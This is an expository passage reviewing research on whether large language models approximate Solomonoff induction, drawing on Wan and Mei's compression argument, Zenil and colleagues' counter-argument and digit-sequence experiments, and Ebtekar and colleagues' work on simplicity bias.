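In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) argue that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff's rule. A model that gives a text a probability of 2^(−1000) can compress it to about 1,000 bits with arithmetic coding, a standard method. The model and the compressed text together form a program that reproduces the text, so they contribute to the text's weight under Solomonoff's prior. Better predictions make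 the compressed text shorter and the contribution larger.

The proof has two weaknesses. It shows that the model contributes some of the prior's total weight, but not that it contributes most of it. Wan and Mei also leave the model's size out of the program length by building the trained model into the reference machine. A model with eight billion 16-bit parameters would otherwise add 128 billion bits. With the model built in, its predictions need only a short program, for the same reason that chess did on Hibbard's chess machine.

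Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the conclusion. Training minimises the average log loss, which a model does by matching the probabilities in the training data. This objective doesn't involve listing programs or giving shorter ones more weight. Zenil and colleagues concede that a network could still learn a procedure like Solomonoff's, but claim that the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

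They also tested 26 models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared each model's log loss with that of a simple predictor that counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this counter a weight of 0.1 cannot fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. On the sequence where each model did worst relative to the counter, the best model was 4.5 bits behind after 24 digits, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128 bits behind.

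The limit of 3.32 bits is stricter than Solomonoff's theory requires. On a reference machine where the counter takes 40 bits to describe, a Solomonoff predictor could fall about 40 bits behind, but it could not keep falling further behind forever. Zenil and colleagues therefore followed six models for 256 digits. Three levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while the other three were still falling further behind. This is better evidence against those three, though they might level off later. The test also discarded any probability that a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, up to 83% for one model, so it may be weak evidence of how the models predict ordinary text.

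Another of their experiments complicates the case for simplicity, because preferring shorter programs made predictions worse. The predictors were given the first 16 bits of a sequence from one of 48 hidden rules and had to predict the next 64. A mixture of candidate programs that gave shorter ones more weight got 65% right, while a mixture that weighted all compatible candidates equally got 75%. Both beat a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits, which got 54%, so having the right kind of candidates helped.

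Ebtekar and colleagues claim that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, which is a weaker claim than Wan and Mei's. They cite a proof that in wide neural networks, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Random settings therefore favour simpler functions, in the sense that a narrower network could compute them. It is unknown whether practical training favours all short programs in the same way.

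They also change what counts as a short description by giving their ideal predictor access to all the information its user already has. For someone with a copy of the play, "the text of *Hamlet*" is a short description. They prove that another predictor can beat this ideal by at most the amount of extra information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. The idea suits language models because the available information can include a pretrained model's weights. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing model comes close to the ideal predictor.

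Researchers have found more direct evidence by training networks on the output of random programs. The networks learned to predict new sequences somewhat as Solomonoff's rule would. Ebtekar and colleagues caution that this can't be due to the data alone, because any finite set of examples is compatible with arbitrary behaviour on new ones. Part of the explanation must lie in the network and its training method, so they propose studying the biases of both before the network is given any data.
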